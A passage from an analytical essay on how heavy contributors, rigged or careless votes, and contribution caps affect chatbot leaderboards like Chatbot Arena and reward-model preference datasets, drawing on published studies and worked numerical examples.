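Chiang and colleagues calculate the intervals as if every vote were an independent draw, so the intervals can be too narrow when a few people with distinctive tastes cast many of the votes. In the invented dataset, the same assumption gave a standard error a quarter of the true size.

Neither team removed votes person by person. Many of a heavy contributor's votes cancel one another out, so on average each affects the ranking far less than a vote a researcher picks after seeing the results.

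### Adding votes that favour one chatbot

Other researchers have simulated deliberate manipulation, in which someone knows which chatbots they are judging and votes to help one of them. These simulations show how a block of votes can affect a ranking when every vote favors the same chatbot.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers and added simulated votes to a log of about 1.7 million real ones. The table shows how many votes it took to move each of the top five chatbots by one place.

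| Chatbot | Place | Votes it already had | Added votes to rise one place | Added votes to fall one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 14,514 | – | 557 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 | 20,071 | 696 | 454 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3 | 77,509 | 903 | 3,125 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 19,307 | 1,236 | 163 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 47,703 | 322 | not reported |

Most of these moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. The number depended a lot on the distance to the next chatbot. GPT-4o mini needed 1,236 votes to pass the chatbot above it but 163 to fall behind the one below. Chatbots near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. One rose from 129th place to 125th with 381 added votes.

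Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, also started from about 1.7 million votes, covering 129 chatbots. They chose the winner of every vote they added, including votes between two other chatbots, and found that hundreds of votes could improve the favoured chatbot's place. In their main example, about 27,000 ordinary votes raised Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, by one place, while votes chosen to help it raised it by 15 places.

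The two teams count votes differently. Huang, Nasr and colleagues' figure of 322 votes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet includes only comparisons in which that chatbot appeared, and finding that many took 18,000 conversations. Min, Pang and colleagues count every vote, including those between other chatbots.

Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 chatbots. Adding less than 2% more votes could lift many chatbots two or three places. With up to 10,000 added votes, or about 10% more, the largest gain was 20 places, and 23 chatbots rose more than ten. Chatbots in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they already had more votes.

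Arena's developers say in a note to Huang, Nasr and colleagues' study that they know of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. At the time, Arena had bot detection and limited how many votes one address could cast in a day.

A single sincere enthusiast could hardly reproduce these effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in about one of every 56 conversations, so someone who casts 280 votes would judge it about five times. It would take about 64 people that active, all choosing it every time, to lift it one place.

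A slight preference shared by all heavy voters could have a larger effect. If we assume that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was winning 60% of its votes, 322 extra wins would raise its win rate by 0.27 percentage points. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes in the 2024 Arena log, so they could produce the same rise by picking this chatbot about 1.2 percentage points more often than other voters did. This estimate is rough, but a difference in taste that small seems entirely possible.

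### How votes on two chatbots move a third

Bradley–Terry training fits all the scores at once, so a chatbot's place depends on votes in which it played no part. Suppose chatbot P has beaten Q in 60 of 100 votes, R has beaten Q in 58 of 100, and nobody has compared P with R. The fitted lead over Q is the logarithm of wins divided by losses:

- P leads Q by ln(60 / 40) = 0.41
- R leads Q by ln(58 / 42) = 0.32

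P therefore ranks first. If R wins six more votes against Q, its lead over Q becomes ln(64 / 42) = 0.42, and P drops to second place although none of its own votes changed. If Q wins the six votes instead, R's lead over Q shrinks to ln(58 / 48) = 0.19. P's lead over R then grows, because Q, which P beat, is now rated closer to R.

On a real leaderboard each chatbot has faced many opponents, so one indirect vote moves it less. Fleisig and colleagues trace the effect of indirect votes to the Borda count, in which a candidate's total depends on which other candidates are included. Removing a whole chatbot has a large effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential chatbot from the Arena release, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 of the remaining chatbots changed places, one of them by ten, and five top-ten memberships changed. Someone who repeatedly compares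 two weak chatbots can thus affect the order of stronger ones without judging them.

### Careless votes

Some visitors may click on an answer without reading it. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) treated about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 chatbots as correct, replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of them with random votes, and followed three chatbots.

| Chatbot | Original place | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
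|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three chatbots moved five places, in opposite directions. Llama-2-13b had fallen two places at 5%. This pattern looks more like chance than a steady effect of carelessness. If every pair met equally often, 10% random votes would shrink the gaps between chatbots without changing their expected order, since every win rate w would become 0.9w + 0.05. The actual order still shifts depending on which votes are replaced. The three chatbots appeared in under 10% of the votes combined, so a few replacements could move each of them. Zhao and colleagues don't know what share of Arena's real votes is careless.

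A site can't easily remove careless votes, because each one looks like a sincere difference of opinion. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. They still agreed little, scoring at most about 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of chatbots with other people's, since people who disagree about individual answers often agree about which chatbots are better. That requires many votes per person, so it would work best on heavy contributors.

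### Arena's test for anomalous voters

Chiang and colleagues describe a test that compares each person's votes with what earlier voters chose. For each new vote, it looks up the past votes on the same pair of chatbots and calculates a p-value, a measure of how surprising the vote is. A vote counts as 0 if it favours the first-listed chatbot and 1 if it favours the second:

p = (1 + number of past votes equal to or higher than the new one) / (1 + number of past votes)

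Suppose 20 of 100 past votes favoured the second chatbot. A new vote for the second gets p = 21/101, or about 0.21. A new vote for the first counts as 0, and every past vote is at least 0, so it gets p = 101/101 = 1.

The test then combines a person's p-values with a method by the statistician Ronald Fisher. After j votes it calculates

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

Surprising votes have small p-values and make M grow faster. The test flags the person if M exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom, which describes how large M usually gets when nothing is unusual. The test runs at five randomly chosen points in the first 100 votes, so that nobody can plan around them.

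To evaluate the test, Chiang and colleagues picked 25 users by hand whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" 100 times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. The results for a significance level of 0.1, which sets how readily the test flags people, were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 |

The test missed almost half of the anomalous users. Chiang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 90%, but this seems to be the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14). That share also depends on half of the sample being anomalous. If only 1% of a site's users were anomalous, a test with the same error rates would flag about eight normal users for every anomalous one. This estimate is uncertain because the false alarm rate is based on a single false alarm among 25 normal users.

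A sincere heavy voter with unusual taste would rarely set off the test as printed. At the 0.1 level, the threshold after 100 votes is about 243, so each vote must add about 2.4 on average. Suppose someone always picks the answer that only 30% of past voters picked. Each vote adds −2 × ln 0.30 = 2.4 when that answer comes from the second-listed chatbot, but nothing when it comes from the first-listed one. If the two cases are equally common, the total, M, reaches only about 120. To cross the threshold, this person would have to pick answers that fewer than 9% of past voters picked, every time.

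A two-sided version, in which the rarer choice always counts as surprising, would be stricter. After 100 votes, it would flag someone who always sides with a minority of 29% or less. Someone with four votes would be flagged only for siding with a minority of about 10% each time. The test can therefore flag a heavy contributor and pass an occasional one with the same taste. In either version, people who vote with the majority pass however many votes they cast, so the test doesn't protect against a common taste that heavy contributors hold more strongly than everyone else.

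### From rankings to reward models

In reward models, as on leaderboards, unexpected labels shift scores the most, and a group that leans one way gains influence with every label it supplies. But reward models don't share leaderboards' extreme sensitivity to two or three votes, which comes from turning scores into ranks. Suppose style B leads style A by 5,001 labels to 4,999. Switching three labels from B to A puts A ahead, but B's lead in the reward score only moves from 0.0004 to −0.0008. A chatbot trained on these scores with the earlier illustrative penalty (τ = 0.1) would use B 49.8% of the time instead of 50.1%, too small a change for anyone to notice.

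Random votes also change a reward model less than they change a ranking. If 10% of the labels in the invented dataset were random, B's share would fall from 56.8% to 56.1%, and its score lead would fall from 0.27 to 0.25.

On a leaderboard, a vote between models Q and R affects model P's rating through a chain of shared opponents. In a preference dataset, each label compares only outputs for the same prompt, so no such chain links one prompt to another. But a neural network trained on these labels uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a heavy contributor's preferences can affect its outputs on topics that person never raised.

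The simulations that add thousands of votes in one direction are therefore a better guide to reward models than the searches that remove two votes. The added votes resemble those of heavy contributors with a shared taste, although someone who likes long answers is not trying to help a particular chatbot.

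## Do the most active contributors judge better than occasional ones?

A dataset could benefit from getting a large share of its labels from a few people if they judged better than everyone else. Whether they do may depend on what they are judging. Some comparisons have a right answer, such as which of two programs runs without an error, while others depend on taste, such as whether a poem should rhyme. Nearly all the evidence on how contributors' activity relates to the quality of their judgments comes from questions with a right answer, because researchers can check those answers.

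### Why they might judge better

Someone who has compared 280 pairs of answers has had more practice than someone who has compared four. They have probably seen a chatbot cite a book that doesn't exist and learned to check. A volunteer who ranks replies for weeks is also more likely to learn the labels and scales explained in OpenAssistant's guidelines than a visitor who stays for ten minutes. *The Active Asteroids Citizen Science Program* (2024) describes a search for asteroids that behave like comets. Researchers gave more weight to volunteers who had classified more images, because they expected practice to bring skill.

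People who keep returning without pay presumably care about the project. Kilcher and colleagues report that over 95% of the OpenAssistant volunteers who answered their survey were glad to have contributed. Careful people may also be more likely to stay. *Personality traits, panel tenure, survey topic, and context* cites a study of a long-running New Zealand survey in which more conscientious people took part more consistently.

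Heavy contributors are also easier to check. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four two-way questions right, so a project can learn little from four labels, but a guesser would almost never get 200 out of 280 right. A project can therefore find and remove unreliable heavy contributors, while it can't reliably identify unreliable occasional ones. The heavy contributors who remain may well judge better than the average visitor.

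### Why they might judge worse

Repetition tires people, and someone on their thousandth comparison may look only at the length and opening line of each reply. OpenAssistant awarded points for finished tasks, which gave volunteers a reason to hurry. Kilcher and colleagues could not rule out that some users ran scripts. A script applies the same rule every time, so consistency alone is not evidence of good judgement.

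Practice can also reinforce a bad habit. The Active Asteroids researchers estimated that at most about 1% of images showed activity, but some volunteers reported it far more often. These volunteers could still get a perfect score on the project's training images, so the researchers gave their answers less weight.

Companies that run paid survey panels also worry about habitual respondents. *The Spanish Political Attitudes Panel (12 waves)* uses a commercial panel that people can join only by invitation, which the company says prevents "professionalization". The company's claim doesn't show that experienced respondents give worse answers. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, on Austrian voters, says repeated participation may make people more familiar with the question format, but may also make them less diligent or make their stated attitudes more extreme. The shift towards extremes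 matters most for preference data, because extreme tastes affect a reward model more than mild ones.

### Volume and accuracy in citizen science

*Citizen ASAS-SN Data Release I* (Christy, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2021) studied Zooniverse volunteers who sorted stars that vary in brightness into types. Up to ten people classified each star, and the most popular answer became its label. The researchers graded each volunteer by how often they chose that answer. The 975 people who made more than 14 classifications had a median grade of 63%, compared with 50% for the 1,007 who made fewer.

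This is the most direct evidence that active volunteers do better, but it is partly circular. Active volunteers cast 99% of the votes, so an occasional volunteer's grade mostly measures agreement with them. The most popular answer was also sometimes wrong. Among stars whose type astronomers already knew, it was right for 89% of pulsating stars but only 49% of rotating ones, so a volunteer who recognised a rotating star would often have lost marks.

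Christy and colleagues also compared people's answers with the known types. Active volunteers with grades above 50% did much better than everyone else. However, the researchers had selected this group for agreement with the majority as well as activity, and the comparison group included the 209 active volunteers with lower grades. These 209 were about a fifth of the active volunteers and disagreed with the majority at least half the time, so activity alone was not a reliable sign of skill.

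The most active volunteers did a larger share of the work in a project to count marine iguanas in drone photographs of the Galápagos. Varela-Jaramillo, Winkelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images*, report that 13,988 volunteers made about 1.4 million classifications, and that the ten most active made 18% of them. The researchers tested whether dropping people who hadn't logged in would improve the results. For images that contained iguanas, dropping them reduced accuracy by 9% in the first phase and 2% in the second, and made no difference in the third.

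Anonymous volunteers averaged 55 classifications each, compared with 114 for registered ones, but many were hardly occasional contributors. Accuracy may also have dropped simply because fewer people looked at each image. The researchers got the best results by counting an image as containing an iguana if at least five of its 20 or 30 viewers had marked one. Requiring a majority missed more animals. They suspect that some images needed highly skilled volunteers and that such people were rare. That supports giving skilled people more influence, but the researchers didn't show that the most skilled volunteers were also the most active.

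Interest in the subject was a poor predictor of accuracy in another project. *Using demographics toward efficient data classification in citizen science* compared the accuracy of 88 volunteers with their education and their interest in the environment. The rank correlations were −0.02 for education and −0.06 for interest, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. People who care about a project may still give it more time, but this result doesn't suggest that they also judge better.

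Having several people judge the same item also helps when there is a right answer. In *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, researchers combined volunteers' identifications of animals in wildlife photographs. The combined answer was right 90% of the time with five volunteers and 95% with ten. One heavy contributor can't provide the same benefit by judging a photograph ten times, because they would probably repeat their own mistakes.

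### Does experience improve judgement?

Active contributors may judge better than occasional ones because people improve with practice or because better judges stay longer. Comparing the two groups can't separate these causes, so Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed the same people over time. They used about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The most active 20% of workers did about 90% of the work. On the largest task, the top 1% each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

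The researchers followed everyone who had completed at least 100 batches of a task. They counted an annotation as correct if most of the other workers who checked it agreed. This standard matched the researchers' own judgement 98% of the time in a sample of 1,000.

| Task | Workers followed | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing part of a picture | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
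| Writing questions and answers about a picture | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking those questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Neither practice nor fatigue changed accuracy much. Workers became faster at checking, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, so speed among experienced workers isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Hata and colleagues conclude that keeping workers longer increases the amount of data but not its quality.

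Workers showed signs of habit. The variety of their writing, measured by the share of two-word sequences that didn't repeat, fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. About 7% of workers on the first task and 2% on the second wrote sentences so general that they would fit almost any picture. These workers were few, but a reward model trained on pooled labels can't correct for a heavy contributor who is one of them.

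An experiment showed how better workers can come to dominate without anyone improving. Hata and colleagues hired 1,134 people to check descriptions and hid questions with known answers among the real ones. Some workers had to get 96% of the hidden questions right, and others only 70%. Average scores were between 93% and 95% in every group and did not differ significantly. But of the 267 people who faced the strict standard and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

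A project that rejects bad work may end up with heavy contributors who are better than average, because the weaker ones leave. OpenAssistant did something similar. Bad ratings cost volunteers points, and moderators had a private "Trollboard" that listed the users with the most complaints. Chatbot Arena's voters never learn whether they voted well, so people who judge badly have no comparable reason to leave.

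Contributors may improve a little at first. Hata and colleagues found that many workers improved briefly over their first few batches and then stayed level. Accuracy on the first five batches of question-writing, which took about 20 minutes, predicted accuracy at the end of a long career with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. An occasional contributor who leaves after four labels may never finish this early improvement, but a regular with 40 labels may be about as good as someone with 280.

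### Annotators who take shortcuts

Even if heavy contributors are no more careless than occasional ones, each careless one supplies far more labels. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) studied what happens when a model learns from people who take shortcuts. They paid 73 people to read short passages and write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about them. They measured signs of low effort, such as writing quickly, copying phrases from the passage, or always listing the correct answer first. People who did worse on puzzles designed to catch hasty answers tended to show more of these signs.

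The researchers trained models on questions from the third of annotators who relied most on a given shortcut, and tested them on everyone else's questions. For comparison, they trained models on the same number of questions from randomly chosen annotators. The models trained on shortcut-takers did worse for five of the six shortcuts. They also did worse for a combined measure, with 83.4% accuracy compared with 86.9% for the models trained on random annotators.

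Part of this gap may come from the test rather than the training. Malaviya and colleagues found that annotators who took shortcuts wrote easier questions, so moving their questions into the training set leaves harder ones in the test set. A model could then score lower even if it had learned just as much. A fairer comparison would test both models on the same questions.

The study provides little evidence about the effect of volume, because the researchers asked people to stop after eight batches, or 32 questions. Within that limit, people didn't take more or fewer shortcuts as they went on, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.02. The closest equivalent to such a shortcut in preference labeling would be always picking the longer answer. Nobody appears to have measured whether heavy contributors to a volunteer preference dataset do this more often than occasional ones.

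### Agreement between users and experts

Two studies compared the votes of ordinary Arena users with the judgements of experts, who were graduate students. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) had three experts judge 100 comparisons of answers to questions about images. Chiang and colleagues had two experts judge 160 comparisons from the main text-based site. These two experts didn't know which chatbot had written which answer, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine.

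| Votes compared | Users agreed with experts | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| VisionArena, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| VisionArena, with ties | 56% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |

In VisionArena, users agreed with experts nearly as often as experts agreed with each other. With 100 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about four points, so even the five-point gap may be chance. The results for Chatbot Arena are more mixed. In the last row, one expert agreed with users more often than with the other expert. In the row above it, the experts agreed with each other at least 12 points more often than with users. Chiang and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Users also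 gave GPT-4-Turbo fewer wins than either expert did.

Neither study breaks these figures down by how active the users were, which would have required many more comparisons. If the most active 1% cast 22% of the votes, as in the larger 2024 log, a sample of 160 votes would include about 35 from them.

The 2023 Chatbot Arena release includes voter IDs, so researchers could compare heavy and occasional voters directly. They could take 1,000 votes from the 42 addresses that cast at least 50 each, and 1,000 from addresses that voted only once or twice, then have experts judge all 2,000 comparisons without knowing which group each came from. If the experts agree with about 75% of the votes, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about two percentage points, so a five-point gap would probably be detectable. At four minutes per comparison, judging them would take one expert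 about 130 hours. The result would describe only 42 heavy voters, and the two groups probably asked different kinds of questions.

### Right answers and tastes

Suppose every label in the invented dataset answers a question with a right answer, and that the ten heavy contributors are right 90% of the time and everyone else 70%. Then 0.28 × 90% + 0.72 × 70% = 75.6% of the labels are right. If all thousand people had given ten labels each, only 70.2% would be right. Limiting how many labels the heavy contributors could give would therefore make this dataset less accurate.

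No such calculation is possible when people choose between a short, plain answer and a long one with headings, because there is no correct choice. Practice might still make heavy contributors more consistent, so that their labels reflect their own preferences more accurately. But with the taste variance and label noise assumed earlier, halving their label noise would reduce the standard error of 2.0 percentage points by less than 0.01, because the labels would still reflect the tastes of only ten people.

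A stronger argument is that experience can improve taste. Someone who has read hundreds of chatbot answers may notice padding that a newcomer mistakes for thoroughness. If newcomers would come to agree after a few months, heavy contributors' preferences could predict well what regular users will want. But heavy contributors may also differ from other people in ways that experience would not remove. The long-term workers whom Hata and colleagues surveyed were older and more often female than the workforce as a whole. *Personality traits, panel tenure, survey topic, and context* cites a Swedish study in which people who were more extraverted, more neurotic or less agreeable were more likely to drop out.

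Real comparisons often mix fact and taste. Chou and colleagues estimated how much a longer answer improved a chatbot's chance of winning a vote. The effect was 0.46 for image captions and 0.36 for creative writing, compared with 0.19 for homework problems, so length mattered more where there was less of a right answer. Chiang and colleagues attribute most disagreements between their experts to prompts without a right answer. A programmer's vote might reflect both expert knowledge that one answer contains a bug and a personal liking for bullet points, and the vote doesn't show how much each contributed. A developer who gives that programmer's votes more weight because of their expertise also gives more weight to their taste in formatting.

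### Who should have more say?

Even with perfect information about skill, people could disagree about how much influence heavy contributors ought to have.

One view is that the people who do the work should shape the result. Someone who gives 280 labels has done 70 times as much for the dataset as someone who gives four, and without such people there might be no open dataset at all. Anyone was free to join and do the same. Volunteers also gave their time expecting their labels to count, so a developer who later discounts those labels wastes some of that time.

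Free time is unevenly distributed, and most people who use a chatbot never had a realistic chance to help train it. Effort can earn contributors thanks, public credit or a vote on how the project is run, but it is less clear why it should earn them a say in how a chatbot talks to strangers. The argument from effort is weaker still on Chatbot Arena and Pick-a-Pic, where volunteers label partly to get free use of the models.

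The opposing view is that each person should count once. Nobody's taste has more authority than anyone else's, so a reward model meant to represent human preferences should give people equal weight, however many clicks they contribute. In the invented dataset, 594 of the 1,000 contributors prefer the short style, and on this view the heavy participation of ten people is a poor reason to give all of them the long one.

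Giving each contributor equal weight does not make a dataset representative of the public, because the people who happen to visit a website are a skewed sample. A popular post on one forum could add hundreds of like-minded visitors who each vote once. Equal weighting would also give extra votes to anyone who uses several accounts or addresses, and it would count a visitor who clicked without reading as much as someone who spent an hour comparing answers.

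On matters of taste, the case for counting each contributor's judgments equally seems stronger to me when a model is meant for the general public, provided the developer is open about who the contributors were. There is a better case for giving the most active contributors more say over topics and rules, because these affect the volunteers themselves. The same applies when a community builds a model mainly for its own use, because the people who did most of the labelling will also be using the model.

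## Does limiting how much each person can contribute help?

The most direct way to make each person's taste count about equally is to limit how many labels one contributor can supply. A cap at collection blocks an account from the site once it reaches a set total, say 40 labels. A cap at selection lets people label as much as they like, but the developer trains on at most 40 labels from each of them. A rate limit restricts how many labels someone can give in an hour or a day but not the total, so a volunteer limited to ten labels a day can still supply 280 in four weeks.

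### Limits in real projects

Kirstain and colleagues limited each Pick-a-Pic user to 1,000 interactions during collection and raised the limit periodically. They list the limit among their measures against misuse of the app, alongside bans for people who judged images unreasonably fast, so they probably didn't intend it to balance tastes. Even if the limit had stayed fixed, 969 people, or 15% of the app's 6,394 users, could have supplied all 968,965 judgements in the dataset.

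A loose cap still gives some protection when the dataset is large. If nobody gives more than c of the N labels, the sum of the squared label counts can't exceed c × N, so the effective number of contributors is at least N / c. With a fixed limit of 1,000 labels per person, Pick-a-Pic's effective number would have been at least 969. At the taste variance and label noise assumed earlier (0.04 and 0.20), the standard error would then be at most about 0.6 percentage points if contributors' tastes were unrelated. These bounds no longer hold if the limit is raised, and the standard error doesn't account for contributors liking the same kind of image.

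The settings for OpenAssistant changed during the project, but the version that Kilcher and colleagues published has no lifetime limit on contributions. It allows each user at most eight pending tasks, meaning tasks neither completed nor cancelled, within five minutes. This stops people from opening many tasks and abandoning them, but someone who finishes each task before starting the next never comes near the limit. Even a stricter rule of eight completed tasks every five minutes would allow 96 an hour, about twice what the average volunteer completed in the whole project.

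The other OpenAssistant limits apply to items or languages. Merging three rankings for each set of replies reduces one person's influence on that set only. If rankers took part in the same proportions as in the invented dataset, heavy contributors would be the majority on nearly a fifth of the sets. The site also stops asking for new opening prompts in a language when more than 1,000 are waiting in the lottery. One prolific writer in a small language could fill much of that queue and prevent other speakers from adding prompts.

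*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests setting Chatbot Arena's limit on votes from the distribution of ordinary use, for example at the median number of queries per user. The paper also aims to restrict honest users as little as possible, but a limit at the median could affect up to half of them. In the invented dataset, the median is four labels. A lifetime limit of four would restrict only a hundred people, but those people supply 64% of the labels. A limit of four a day would restrict them much less, because a heavy contributor could still reach 280 labels in 70 days.

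### What a cap does to the invented dataset

The table shows the effect of a cap at selection in three situations. In the third column, all ten heavy contributors and 40% of everyone else prefer the long style B. In the fourth, people's tastes differ but are unrelated to how active they are. In the last, everyone has the same probability of picking B, so the taste variance is zero and the label noise is 0.24.

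| Cap per person | Labels kept | B's share, heavy contributors share a taste | Standard error, unrelated tastes | Standard error, identical tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 56.8% | 2.0 points | 0.49 points |
| 40 | 7,600 | 43.2% | 1.2 points | 0.56 points |
| 4 | 4,000 | 40.6% | 0.95 points | 0.77 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 40.6% | 1.55 points | 1.55 points |

With a cap of 40, the ten heavy contributors keep 400 labels, all for B. The other contributors keep all 7,200 of theirs, of which 2,880 are for B. B therefore has 3,280 of 7,600 labels, or 43.2%, and the reward model now favours the short style A, as most of the people do. A cap of 4 leaves everyone with four labels, so B's share of the labels equals its share of the people. At a cap of 144, the labels split evenly, with 4,320 of 8,640 for B, and any higher cap gives B the majority. Pick-a-Pic's limit of 1,000 would have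 changed nothing, because nobody in the example gave more than 280.

When tastes are unrelated, a cap of 40 labels per person raises the effective number of contributors from 106 to 331. By the earlier formula, the error variance becomes 0.04 / 331 + 0.20 / 7,600 ≈ 0.00015, which gives an error of 1.2 points. The error is lowest, at 0.94 points, with a cap of about seven, and barely changes between four and ten. Caps below four increase it because each person's few labels no longer average out their slips. When tastes are identical, only the number of labels matters, so any cap that discards labels increases the error.

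A cap helps much more when heavy contributors share a taste. In that case, the cap of 40 moves B's share by 13.6 points and reverses the result. When their tastes are unrelated, the cap lowers the standard error by less than one point, and the result was already ten points from a tie. The case for a cap therefore depends mostly on heavy contributors sharing tastes, and the published figures for volunteer projects don't establish whether they do.

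When questions have a right answer, a cap can make the labels less accurate. In the earlier example where heavy contributors are more accurate, a cap of 40 lowers the share of correct labels from 75.6% to 71.1%.

The published counts for the 2023 Chatbot Arena release suggest that only its 42 most active addresses cast 50 votes or more. If so, a cap of 50 votes per address would discard 2,221 votes, or 7% of the release, and reduce those addresses' share from 13% to 7%. It would also guarantee that the effective number of contributors is at least 616, whereas without a cap the published figures are compatible with a number as low as 180. That seems a small loss of data for the protection. However, these figures don't show whether a reward model trained on the capped votes would be any different.

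### Lost prompts and small languages

Discarding a label from Chatbot Arena or Pick-a-Pic may also discard the prompt that its contributor wrote. The loss is worst where few people contribute, as may be true of some of OpenAssistant's smaller languages.

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 labels concern replies in Slovenian. One heavy contributor gave 280 of them, and five occasional contributors gave four each. A cap of 40 leaves 60 labels and a cap of 4 leaves 24. The effect on the model depends on what it was supposed to learn from them:

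- If speakers' tastes differ as assumed earlier, the standard error for their average taste falls from 19 points to 15 with a cap of 40, and to 12 with a cap of 4. All three are too large to be much use, but one person's taste dominates less.
- If the labels mostly record something that all speakers would agree on, such as whether a reply is grammatical, the error rises from 2.8 points to 6.3 and 10.

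A developer could reasonably exempt small languages from a cap for judgments of grammar or accuracy and keep the cap for judgments of style. But a single label usually reflects both, so the exemption would also bring back some of the heavy contributors' taste in style.

It also matters which labels are kept. Keeping each person's first 40 is simple, but Pick-a-Pic users made an average of 14.5 judgements per prompt, so the first 40 would cover only about three prompts. A random 40 would cover many more, and would come from the whole time the person took part instead of only their first days, when they were still learning the task.

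### Discouraged volunteers and second accounts

Capping contributions during collection turns away the people most willing to work. Of OpenAssistant's survey respondents, 62% found the tasks enjoyable and 41% found them repetitive. Some volunteers would probably resent being stopped at 40 rankings, while others might welcome a change. OpenAssistant let people choose a type of task or get one from a random draw weighted towards what the project needed. A site built this way could cap only rankings and offer heavy contributors other work, such as checking messages for spam.

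Capping each person's labels when selecting data seems better to me than capping them during collection, provided the project records who gave each label and tells volunteers that some of their labels may go unused. A cap at selection lets volunteers keep contributing. It also lets a developer loosen the cap later or compare several versions, which isn't possible if the site never collected the extra labels.

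Neither kind of cap works if people can easily open extra accounts. Under a cap of 40, a person who wants to supply 280 labels needs seven accounts. If all ten heavy contributors in the example did this, B would be back at 56.8%, and the effective number of contributors would appear to be 370 instead of the true 106. B would regain its majority even if only five of the ten evaded the cap.

If Pick-a-Pic or Chatbot Arena limited contributions, even an honest user would have a motive to open a second account, because more judgements bring more free images or answers. A leaderboard discourages this, since splitting work across several accounts also splits the points. An older version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* names Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many users, as a particular security concern, and mentions plans for an optional login.

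Huang, Nasr and colleagues put the cost of evading a limit into a formula. If someone wants to cast N votes and each account may cast m, the accounts cost

⌈N / m⌉ × price of one account

where the brackets mean rounding up. A lower limit raises the number of accounts, and a required login raises the price of each one. Honest users rarely pay anything extra, because most already have an email or social media account. But the researchers warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous, so a login could change the tastes in the dataset while it protects them from manipulation. The price may also stay low. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, point out that Hugging Face accounts, which 3D Arena requires of its voters, are easy to create.

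Limits on internet addresses can also discard labels from occasional contributors. If 100 such contributors share one address and submit 400 labels in total, a cap of 40 labels per address keeps only a tenth of them.

### What privacy research has learned about caps

Researchers have studied per-person limits most thoroughly as a way to protect privacy. Differential privacy is a guarantee that a published result would look almost the same with or without any one person's data. Analysts achieve it by adding random noise, and they need more noise when a single person can change the result more. A cap on contributions lets them add less noise, but it means discarding some data.

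Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, analysed this trade-off, starting with the task of publishing a total. Let xᵢ be the number of labels that person i gave, T the cap and ε the privacy parameter, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The expected error is at most

T / ε + Σ max(0, xᵢ − T)

The first term is the noise, and the second is the number of labels that the cap cuts off. Raising the cap by one label adds 1 / ε to the noise and keeps one more label from each person still above the cap. The best cap therefore leaves about 1 / ε people above it, no matter how far they exceed it.

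Applied to the invented dataset, the formula gives these limits on the error in publishing the total of 10,000 labels:

| Privacy parameter ε | Cap of 4 | Cap of 40 | No one above the cap (280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (weakest privacy) | 6,008 | 2,480 | 560 |
| 0.05 | 6,080 | 3,200 | 5,600 |
| 0.005 (strongest privacy) | 6,800 | 10,400 | 56,000 |

The best cap depends on the level of privacy, even for one set of contributors. Amin and colleagues found the same pattern in MovieLens, a collection of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. They capped contributions at the median, at the 95th percentile and at the value their analysis recommends. Each fixed percentile worked well at one level of privacy and badly at others. Capping at the median, the usual rule of thumb, is therefore a poor general rule, which also casts doubt on setting a rate limit at the median of ordinary use.

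Later researchers have looked for better ways to choose the limit. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives a method that comes within a factor of two of the best possible choice in some settings. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), on measuring the effect of advertisements, sets a new cap every day from a quantile of the number of records per person that day. A volunteer site could do the same, since its activity may jump when someone famous mentions it. *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard cutoff with weights.

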